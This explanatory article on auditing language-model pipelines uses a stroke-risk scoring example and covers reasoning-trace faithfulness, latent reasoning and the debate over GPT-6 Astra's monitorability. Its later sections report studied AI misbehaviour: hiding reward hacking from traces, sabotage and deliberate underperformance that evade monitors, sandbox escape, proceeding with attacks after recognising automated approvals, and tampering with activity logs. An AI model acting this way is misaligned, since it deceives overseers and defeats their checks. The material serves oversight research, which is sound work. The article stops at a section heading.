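# Auditing language-model pipelines through inspectable intermediate artifacts instead of reasoning traces

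## What it takes to audit a language-model pipeline

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations that use one for consequential work often build a pipeline, a system that reaches its result through several stages, at least one of them run by a language model. One stage may pull facts out of a document, another apply rules to those facts, and another draft a recommendation. An intermediate artifact is an explicit output of a stage, such as a table, database query, checklist, plan or proof, that the system stores where somebody can read, check or edit it before the next stage uses it.

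A language-model pipeline is auditable to the degree that someone other than its builder can reconstruct, check and contest how it reached a result. Some argue that auditors should work from its intermediate artifacts, and that the model's reasoning text and unwritten internal computation are poor substitutes.

### An example: scoring the risk of a stroke

A hypothetical pipeline in a heart clinic reads the notes of a patient with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disturbance that raises the risk of stroke, and fills in a table of risk factors. A short program then applies a scoring rule, CHA2DS2-VASc, to the table. A final stage recommends for or against anticoagulants, drugs that make the blood less likely to clot. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* lists the points: one each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease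 and female sex; one for ages 65 to 74, or two for ages 75 and over; and two for an earlier stroke or similar clotting event. The total corresponds to an expected yearly risk of stroke.

The patient is a man of 76 with hypertension, diabetes and an old stroke, so his correct score is 6. The pipeline misreads his age as 67, omits the stroke and calculates a score of 3. A reviewer who corrects only the age gets 4.

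| | Patient's actual history | Pipeline's table | Table after the reviewer corrects the age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 76 (2 points) | 67 (1 point) | 76 (2 points) |
| Hypertension | yes (1) | yes (1) | yes (1) |
| Diabetes | yes (1) | yes (1) | yes (1) |
| Earlier stroke | yes (2) | missing (0) | missing (0) |
| Score | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Someone who checked only the final recommendation would miss all of this, because the recommendation would be correct. *A nomogram for predicting left atrial thrombus or spontaneous echo contrast* summarises guidance that suggests anticoagulants for men who score 2 or more and women who score 3 or more, so scores of 3, 4 and 6 all lead to the same advice. The same misreading would harm a different patient. A man of 76 with no other risk factor scores 2, but if the pipeline reads his age as 67, he scores 1 and falls below the threshold.

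### Reasoning traces and latent reasoning

Current models usually write text for their own use, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, so it writes an intermediate result in a "scratchpad" and feeds it back in as input. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) adds that this practice makes models easier to interpret. In the clinic, the trace might be a page of prose in which the model notes that the patient is 67 and then weighs his other conditions.

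The scoring program takes the table as its input and never uses the reasoning trace. The table has a fixed field for each risk factor, whereas a trace has no fixed fields and may leave out things that influenced the answer. A trace is therefore not an artifact like the table, even though people can read it. It can still help an observer tell what the model is doing. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well an observer can do this from the model's reasoning, actions and outputs together.

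Latent reasoning is computation inside the model that never appears as text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes it as reasoning in "opaque continuous vectors", or long lists of numbers. Developers have a motive to encourage it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) explains that moving the intermediate steps into a small number of these vectors makes reasoning more efficient but sacrifices the readable chain. In June 2026, the DiffusionGemma paper still treated it as an open question whether the leading models would shift entirely to latent reasoning. Text discards a lot of information, which favours vectors, but models learn to reason in natural language early in training and would need strong pressure to stop. Three months later, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind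 OpenAI's Astra model had improved its performance and would also cause it to reveal less of its "thinking".

Such a shift would weaken any audit that relies on reasoning traces, but auditors could still check the clinic's table, because even a model that reasons entirely in vectors must enter an age there.

### Four tasks for the auditor

An auditor needs to be able to reconstruct what happened, check each step, find which step failed, and intervene.

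To reconstruct a run, an auditor needs the notes as the pipeline received them, the table as it stood when the scoring program ran, the score and the recommendation. Logs often omit some of what is needed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. In another hypothetical case from the paper, an assistant tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the sent email, an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy.

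Checking each step means comparing the table with the notes and the score with the rule. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a check of the final answer alone can miss. It used a benchmark of medical calculations that had accepted any final number within 5% of the right one. The paper instead graded the choice of formula, the values extracted from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and counted a case as correct only if all four passed. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that drop presumably reflects the new scheme's narrower numerical tolerance, but the paper also found correct answers that rested on invented intermediate steps.

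An auditor who knows that a result is wrong still has to locate the fault, and stored outputs can help. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Eleven models received 30 invented patient descriptions, in Portuguese and in English, and were asked for the risk factors, a numerical risk estimate and a final risk category. They extracted the standard risk factors almost perfectly, but their final categories were much less reliable. The best model's agreement with the expert panel was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a spreadsheet to apply the published formula to the extracted values. In the 20 cases to which the formula applied, agreement rose from 0.15–0.61, depending on the model, to 0.85–0.90. Most of the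 errors therefore arose after extraction, in calculating the risk and applying the thresholds.

In other tasks, errors occur at different stages. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) attributes 80 errors to extraction and 66 to the calculating tool that the system generated. The extraction errors cluster in scores that require clinical judgement, such as judgements about timing or conditions that the notes only imply. A builder who keeps the output of only one stage is guessing where the errors will occur. In the stroke example, the entries in the table do add up to 3, so only comparing the table with the notes exposes the error.

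Intervening means changing an artifact and rerunning the later stages from the changed version. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a system in which the user can change one CHA2DS2-VASc variable and see the effect on the score. The reviewer who gets 4 has done this, and the intervention itself worked, but the score is still wrong because the reviewer had not finished checking.

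Nian and colleagues draw the boundaries somewhat differently, treating auditability as a property of the system, auditing as the process that relies on it, and accountability as the goal. Their auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. They focus on agents, which act by sending messages or making payments, and on rules such as "this tool requires prior approval". A pipeline can satisfy every rule of that kind and still get a patient's age wrong, so an auditor still has to check the substance of each step separately. However, an auditor could complete all four tasks above without establishing who is responsible for the error.

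### Origins of the argument

The case for artifacts draws on an older dispute about statistical models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to explaining an opaque predictive model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even where the two models agree, they may rely on different features. Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly, and CHA2DS2-VASc is one such rule.

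The remedy covers only part of a pipeline, because the stage that reads the notes remains opaque and a transparent rule does not protect against bad inputs. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The score uses more than 130 factors, which people type in by hand. If they make errors in 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

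In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun made a related argument about machine learning in general, writing for Ought, which was building the research assistant Elicit. They contrasted outcome-based systems, which developers train as a whole on the quality of the final result, with process-based systems, in which developers divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they had not watched many similar telescopes unfold. Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred process-based systems for two reasons. Nobody has outcomes to train on for long-range questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, and a capable system trained to score well on some measure of success may learn to game that measure. They conceded that there is often pressure toward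 outcome-based training, because training all the parts together can almost always improve any one metric, though it erodes the separate meaning of the parts.

In *Externalized reasoning oversight* (August 2022), Lanham proposed making a language model think out loud and using that text to oversee it. This works only if the visible reasoning actually produces the answer, and much of Lanham's plan was to devise tests for that. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or an artifact actually produced the answer, and auditing with artifacts requires it as much as auditing with traces does.

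### The premises, and how each can fail

The general argument rests on four premises: the work can be split into stages, something other than the model can check each stage's output, the final answer depends on those outputs, and the operator keeps accurate records. Each premise is a testable claim about a particular system.

A study using real hospital records split the work much as in the stroke example. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), six models extracted values from the records of 255 patients at a German heart centre, and ordinary code computed CHA2DS2-VASc and two other scores. Agreement with expert cardiologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.78, compared with 0.32 for the same models working alone and 0.31 for the scores the treating physicians had documented.

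Dividing the work into stages does not account for all of that gain. When code still computed the scores but the models received passages from the medical literature instead of expert-written extraction instructions, agreement was only 0.39. How the extraction stage was specified evidently mattered a great deal. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) applies the same division more broadly, layering a visible process above the model's opaque reasoning.

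The second premise requires a checker, a person or program, separate from the model, that decides whether an artifact is acceptable. A program can easily confirm that the points add up or that the age field holds a possible age. But 67 is a possible age, so the checker has to compare it with the notes to catch the error. Some entries have no settled answer to compare with. Roeschl and colleagues found that their pipeline did worse on items that need interpretation, such as grading heart-failure symptoms, and the expert cardiologists also agreed least on these items.

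Dependence is harder to see from outside. The stroke score must depend on the table, because the table is the program's only input. The recommendation, however, might not depend on the score. If a language model writes the recommendation with the notes still available, it might pick up the old stroke from them and disregard the score. This fault is called bypass, where the model reaches its answer directly from the input without using the artifact. Leakage is a different fault, where the artifact passes information to the next stage beyond its readable content, perhaps through the wording of a comment field.

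Listing a score's components next to the total does not establish that the total depends on them, either. When Roeschl and colleagues asked models working alone for both, the totals for CHA2DS2-VASc matched the listed components more than 97% of the time. For EuroSCORE II, a more complicated formula for the risk of heart surgery, five of the six models gave totals that matched their listed components in at most 15.8% of cases.

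An auditor can test directly whether the answer depends on an artifact by editing the artifact and checking whether the answer changes. The edit has to be one that should change the answer. Restoring the missing stroke to the patient's table wouldn't test this, because the score was already above the threshold and the recommendation should stay the same. Deleting hypertension and diabetes from the faulty table lowers the score to 1. If the pipeline still recommends anticoagulants, something other than the score is driving the recommendation.

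*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition of provenance as "a record that describes the origins and processing of data". For the patient's age, this would be a pointer to the line in the notes from which the model took the number, plus an entry for every later change. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log lacks a field that a rule refers to, nobody can tell from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a clinic whose log has no field for the editor's identity cannot use it to show that a clinician changed the age from 67 to 76.

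The same paper ranks protection against tampering from weakest to strongest: none, logs that only allow additions, logs that link entries cryptographically, and logs with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. None of these levels helps with an entry that was wrong when the pipeline wrote it. Overhead seems a minor obstacle. The paper's test system, which checked actions before they ran and kept tamper-evident records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a working prototype that fits into existing software with modest effort. It leaves to future studies how auditors and regulators would use such a trail and whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

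## The model's reasoning trace as an audit record

Besides the notes, the table and the score, the clinic's auditor might ask for the model's reasoning trace, the text it wrote while filling in the table. The trace looks like a ready-made audit record because it uses ordinary language and runs in order from the question to the answer. Its value as evidence depends on how much of the model's work is done through the text and whether the auditor can read it.

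### Why models write their steps down

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce each token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed stack of processing units called transformer blocks, and uses the result to pick the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning trace consists of ordinary tokens that come before the answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, illustrated the process in September 2026 with a model that has to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, then backtracks and answers 3 and 7.

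Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. A trace that omits an important consideration earns the same reward as one that includes it if the answer is right. This training therefore favours traces that are useful to the model, which may not be complete accounts for a reader.

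Models have nevertheless had to write a lot down to solve hard problems. Within a single pass, each block needs the previous block's output, so the number of blocks limits how many dependent calculations the model can complete in sequence before it produces a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 400 sequential operations for one pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. If a problem needs a longer chain, the model has to use the trace as a scratchpad.

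In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cites a mathematical version of this argument by Li and colleagues (2024). They proved that a fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can solve only a restricted class of problems, roughly those solvable in a few rounds of parallel computation. If the same transformer can first write T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. The brief also cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who distinguish traces that carry out computation the model needs to reach its answer from traces that rationalise an answer it could have reached without them.

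Dividing a task into small pipeline stages makes each stage easier, and a capable model may be able to do an easy stage without writing out its reasoning. Finding an age in a page of notes, for example, does not take a long chain of dependent steps. The trace of such a stage may be accurate, but the difficulty of the task does not guarantee it.

### What the text can leave out

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, notes that a reasoning trace does not represent a model's full computation. At each token the model computes many thousands of numbers and emits one word or fragment. It can use some of those numbers directly when computing later tokens, so the words don't carry all the information passed forward. Researchers have mostly studied how much a trace omits by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

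Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was "A". The models then chose "A" more often on the new question. Across 13 tasks, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern but gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

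Lanham, who had proposed overseeing models through their visible reasoning, tested the idea with colleagues at Anthropic in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them or replaced them with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks, and larger models depended less on the trace in most tasks. Researchers have since run similar editing tests on structured artifacts.

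Both studies used models that had not been trained specifically to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, repeated the exercise with two that had been, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, an answer embedded in the question's metadata, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They considered only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude's trace acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

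Unfaithful traces were on average longer than faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on difficult problems increased acknowledgement at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model in six environments where it could earn reward by exploiting a planted flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2%.

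The hints in these tests were easy to use, which limits what the low percentages imply. Deng and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models hints that were hard to decode (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). The traces nearly always contained evidence that the model had used the hint. These results are consistent with the earlier ones because a model can use a professor's opinion without mentioning it but has to write out a long calculation.

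In the stroke example, the equivalent of a planted hint would be a line in the notes where another doctor recommends anticoagulants. The model might adopt that advice and then write a trace that cites only hypertension and diabetes. OpenAI's safety report on a current model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes much the same behaviour. One test inserted an influence into health questions to check whether a monitor could detect its effect. The influence shifted Astra's answers, but the trace often contained a rationale that appeared independent of it.

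### Who gets to read the trace

Developers can read everything their models write, but their customers often cannot. Raschka notes that OpenAI has hidden most of the trace from users since o1, its first reasoning model. Customers may receive a summary instead. According to its documentation for the Claude 4 models (2025), Anthropic also provided summaries and asked customers who needed the full text to contact the company. Google introduced "thought summaries" for its Gemini models the same year. DeepSeek's interface, however, returned R1's full trace, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can store every token.

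A summary adds one more model-written stage between the auditor and the event. If it doesn't mention the other doctor's advice, the auditor cannot tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summary left it out. Sometimes there is no summary. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra through the interface that users have, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cybersecurity runs. AISI warned that such gaps could undermine monitoring that relies on summaries, including its own.

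Specialist evaluators get more access than customers, but on the developer's terms. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the trace on two of those days. It compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's rather than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's, because it had no access to Sol's traces. The clinic's auditor is in a weaker position than either organisation. The clinic stores the table of risk factors itself, but the full trace may exist only on the servers of a company with which the auditor has no contract.

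### Latent reasoning and looped transformers

Even complete access to the reasoning trace would be less useful if models did more of their work outside the text. One way to do this is to increase the computation behind each token. An ordinary transformer passes its activations through each block once before picking a token, while a looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, passes them through some or all of its blocks several times.

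Raschka explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model released in July 2026. It has 22 blocks, each with its own weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The text enters block 1 as lists of numbers and leaves block 22 changed. An ordinary model would then choose a token, but Nanbeige runs the result through all 22 blocks again before choosing. It therefore performs 44 block operations while storing the weights of only 22 blocks. Looping saves memory, but the second round takes as much computation as 22 additional blocks would.

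The number of rounds varies between designs. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 operations per token. In other designs, a small learned component sets the number of rounds for each token. Geiping and colleagues (2025) varied the number during training so that whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64 rounds. Extra rounds stopped helping after about eight on a test of everyday common sense, but kept improving results on school mathematics and programming.

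These additional rounds are a form of latent reasoning, but a looped model can still write a trace, and it still has to reduce its work to a token at the end of each set of rounds. The "full-bandwidth transformer", which Raschka also describes, weakens that constraint by feeding the model's final list of numbers for one token directly into the computation of the next. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* considers looping less worrying than older recurrent designs, in which a hidden state builds up without limit across an entire run.

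Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to use loops. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka discusses, estimated that a looped model needs about 7% to 18% less training computation than a comparable conventional model to predict text equally well. But Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two rounds brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

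About two days before OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. On the day of the release, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) described safety experts' alarm about the design in *Fortune*. OpenAI had not confirmed the design, although Raschka thought the report very likely correct.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring through traces was fragile and getting worse, but attributed this to causes other than architecture. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also publicly attributed the decline to models becoming more intelligent.

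The critics were mostly worried about what would come next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Pachocki's statement was compatible with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He also asked whether Astra showed an unusually large jump in what it could do without writing out its reasoning, and whether the new design made it natural to build much deeper models later. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, disagreed that a limit on depth is reassuring in itself. Specialists in the theory of circuits had told him that such a limit has to be very low before it rules out much.

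*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* collects these exchanges and includes an estimate that supports Irving's point. Experiments with open-weight models suggested that making a model about 1.3 times deeper doubles the length of the problems it can solve without a trace. If that held exactly, a model twice as deep could solve problems about six times as long. According to the essay, the estimate is uncertain, and repeated rounds will probably help less than new layers. Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4, so it doesn't show how Astra's depth compares with that of its immediate predecessor.

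AISI answered one of Greenblatt's questions by giving models competition mathematics problems and requiring an answer with no written working. It measured difficulty by how long the problems take a skilled human, and found the level at which each model succeeds half the time. This was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautioned that Astra might have been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate its result. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported tests of more models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI now put Astra at about 40 minutes and the best earlier model at about 6. Both sets of figures show a large jump.

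Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its trace. Researchers measure this controllability by giving a model a problem and an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters. High controllability is a problem for an auditor, because a model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to shape it for other reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that none complied more than 15.4% of the time. Six months later, among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI compares traces of similar length because long ones are harder to control. In its own tests, AISI measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and also found that control weakened as the reasoning grew longer.

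It is harder to establish whether looping caused any of this. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for the rise in controllability, which had grown during reinforcement learning. Raschka added that a trace may be shorter because a better model makes fewer false starts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but nobody treats Sol's lower token count as evidence that it is dangerously opaque.

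OpenAI published its fuller account in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examined two rough indicators, controllability and the ability to solve problems without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can raise controllability. The ability to work without a trace improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with "some architectural changes". *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gave further evidence for the link with text prediction and argued that looping can add to the effect.

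OpenAI's confident statement in September was therefore about controllability, while the critics were mainly worried about unwritten reasoning, which OpenAI's own later study linked partly to architecture. It is still unsettled how much of Astra's jump came from its design. The less disputed cause, better text prediction, is more troubling for someone planning an audit. Nearly every developer wants it, so traces are likely to become less informative even if nobody builds another looped transformer.

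### Traces and actions compared as evidence

An auditor can look at what the model did instead of reading its trace, and Guan and colleagues compared the two approaches. In their tests, one model carries out a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about the first model's work. The monitor sees the trace alone, the actions and final output alone, or everything. The question may be whether a planted hint changed the answer, which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the result has a certain property, such as being code that passes its tests by cheating.

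*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. On this measure, monitors that read traces did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly.

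OpenAI ran the same suite on Astra nine months later. Access to the trace still helped the monitor, but Astra's traces helped less than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the gap came from traces that were very short or empty, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more. Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, though not always because it was more open. In two of the tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged influences more openly, but in another, both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra was worse at concealing it. With all the evidence available, Astra was still generally harder to monitor than Sol.

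OpenAI also tested Astra by instructing it to misbehave and, in some cases, to avoid notice. The model could sometimes escape detection, but its success depended heavily on the task and on what the monitor could read.

| What Astra was instructed to do | Monitor reading only the trace | Monitor reading the trace and the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a company's software while doing ordinary work | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | A specialised monitor missed almost nothing |
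| Attack a decoy server, after learning that a monitor was reading its trace | Caught fewer attacks than the 100% it caught when Astra did not know | Caught every attack |
| Deliberately answer test questions wrongly and avoid detection | Caught fewer than 11% of cases | OpenAI's general-purpose monitor caught almost none |
| Solve a hard mathematics problem in secret during a coding task | Not reported separately | Caught every case |

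The monitor can catch destructive acts from the actions themselves, even when the trace is empty, but it has almost no evidence that a wrong test answer was deliberate, because deliberate failure looks like ordinary failure. The mathematics problems all required Astra to write at least 1,000 tokens, and Astra could not do that much reasoning outside the trace. This agrees with the earlier work on difficult clues. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else, and concluded that the main risk is misbehaviour that requires little reasoning.

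Monitors that rely on actions are also becoming less effective. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning traces. 凤凰网科技 reported that in the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to take part in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that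 required the most complicated sequence of actions.

None of these experiments compares a trace with an intermediate artifact like the clinic's table. In the experiments, an "action" is a command, a file change or a final message, in whatever form the model chose, and the monitor has to infer its purpose. Someone checking an age in the clinic's table doesn't need to know why the model entered it. The experiments do show that combining kinds of evidence usually helps, and that the trace is most useful for questions about purpose.

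### What a trace can show that an artifact leaves out

Suppose the patient's notes contain an old letter that gives his age as 67 and a date of birth that makes him 76. The age field can hold only one number. If the model writes in its trace that the two sources conflict and that it chose the letter, a reviewer who reads this will know where to look, whereas the table shows 67 with no sign of the conflict. The builder could add a field for conflicting evidence, but only after foreseeing that kind of doubt. A trace can record doubts and rejected options that nobody designed a field for.

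Intent is the clearest example of what a reasoning trace can show and a log of actions can miss. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where attacking outside systems was off limits or of doubtful legitimacy. Astra often asked the user for permission, and in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. An auditor who saw only the request, the reply and the attack might think Astra had misunderstood the reply. But in some of these runs, Astra wrote in its trace that it recognised the replies as automated.

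Traces can also help protect the other records. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with logs of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully tampered with the reasoning. An auditor with only the logs would have relied on records the agents were trying to change.

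For reasons like these, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended monitoring traces alongside other safety methods and acknowledged that some misbehaviour would get through. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), AISI's report of May 2026, similarly treats the trace as one of five sources of evidence, together with behaviour, internal activations, memory and training for honesty. Monitoring traces works only while models have no strong reason to censor them, and a developer can create such a reason by accident. When Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for revealing in its trace that it planned to cheat, the model stopped writing about the plan but continued to cheat.

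*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues that training can make traces more informative. A monitor can learn about an output from a trace only if the two have nonzero mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Even then, the monitor may fail to extract the information or may judge it badly. The paper tests two forms of training. One rewards the model when a monitor that reads its trace reaches the correct verdict. The other needs no correct verdicts and rewards traces that reveal more about the output than the question alone does. Both made monitors more accurate in several test environments, and the traces did not degenerate into text written to please the monitor.

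Training rewarded Baker's model for hiding a plan, whereas these methods reward disclosure. That may explain the different outcomes. A trace can predict the output well without describing what caused it, so an auditor would have to test faithfulness separately. It is also unclear whether the gains would hold in a model with Astra's control over its own text. OpenAI lists training for monitorability among the remedies it is investigating and says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit. Gizmodo noted that the company has not said how it would define that limit.

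## Intermediate steps carried out by a program or proof checker

An ordinary program computes the clinic's score, so the scoring stage leaves no reasoning trace. An auditor who wants to know why the score is 3 can rerun the program on the table and get the same result. Builders can extend this arrangement by having the model write something that software can execute or verify, such as a program, a database query, the input to a logic solver or a formal proof. The model still decides what to write, but its unwritten computation cannot change what the software then does with the text.

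### The stroke score as a program

The rule for CHA2DS2-VASc fits into a few lines of Python, a common programming language:

```
def stroke_score(p):
    score = 0
    if p["age"] >= 75:
        score += 2
    elif p["age"] >= 65:
        score += 1
    if p["sex"] == "female":
        score += 1
    for factor in ["heart_failure", "hypertension",
                   "diabetes", "vascular_disease"]:
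        if p.get(factor):
            score += 1
    if p.get("earlier_stroke"):
        score += 2
    return score
```

Here `p` is the table the model extracted from the notes. In the faulty table, the age of 67 fails the first test and passes the second, and the last test adds nothing because the stroke is missing. The program therefore returns 3 instead of 6.

A reviewer can check this program against the published rule once and then rely on it for every patient. The check has to cover boundary values and missing entries. If the programmer had typed `> 75` instead of `>= 75`, the program would still score this 76-year-old patient correctly, but a man of exactly 75 with no other risk factor would get 1 instead of 2 and fall below the threshold for anticoagulants. This program treats a missing entry as "no". A stricter program would halt until the entry was supplied, which would have caught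 the missing stroke but not the wrong age.

The clinic applies one rule to everybody, so an engineer can write the program in advance. When the questions vary, the model has to write a new program for each one. In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced PAL (program-aided language models), in which a model turns a word problem into Python and an interpreter runs it. The model no longer had to do the arithmetic, a common source of errors at the time. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues extended the idea to several formal languages in Faithful Chain-of-Thought, and argued that the formal text is a faithful explanation of the answer because a solver computes the answer from it. The same year, Pan and colleagues published Logic-LM, which used logic solvers and sent their error messages back to the model so that it could correct the formal text it had written.

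Later experiments have found that handing the last step to a tool makes the answer depend on the artifact again. But this dependence covers only the path from the formal text to the answer, so an auditor still has to check that each program the model writes represents the question.

### Database queries and logic solvers

Suppose a manager at the clinic asks how many patients with atrial fibrillation received an anticoagulant in 2025. A model translates the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

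```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM patients JOIN prescriptions USING (patient_id)
WHERE diagnosis = 'atrial fibrillation'
  AND drug_class = 'anticoagulant'
  AND year = 2025;
```

The database pairs each patient with that patient's prescriptions, keeps the pairs that meet all three conditions and counts them. If one patient had four prescriptions, another had one and a third had none, the query returns 5 because it counts prescriptions. The manager asked about patients, so the right answer is 2. Replacing `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)` corrects the query. The number 5 doesn't look suspicious, but anyone who knows SQL can find the fault in the stored query, which would not be possible if the model had answered only "5".

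A logic solver takes facts and rules written as formulas and works out what follows from them. Suppose a drug trial accepts only patients over 65, and Ana is 70. The correct translation of the rule is "if someone may join, that person is over 65". To find out whether Ana may join, the solver assumes that she may not and looks for a contradiction. It finds none, so her eligibility does not follow from the rule; she might fail some other requirement. If the model reverses the rule and writes "if someone is over 65, that person may join", the same assumption produces a contradiction, and the solver concludes that Ana is eligible.

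According to *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), having a language model translate a problem into a formal language for a solver has the benefit of confining the model's randomness to the translation step. The choice of formal language affects how often that step fails. In the paper's comparison of four languages, standard first-order logic gave the best results and a rule language called Pyke gave the worst. Some translation errors occurred in only one of the languages.

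### What Lean verifies

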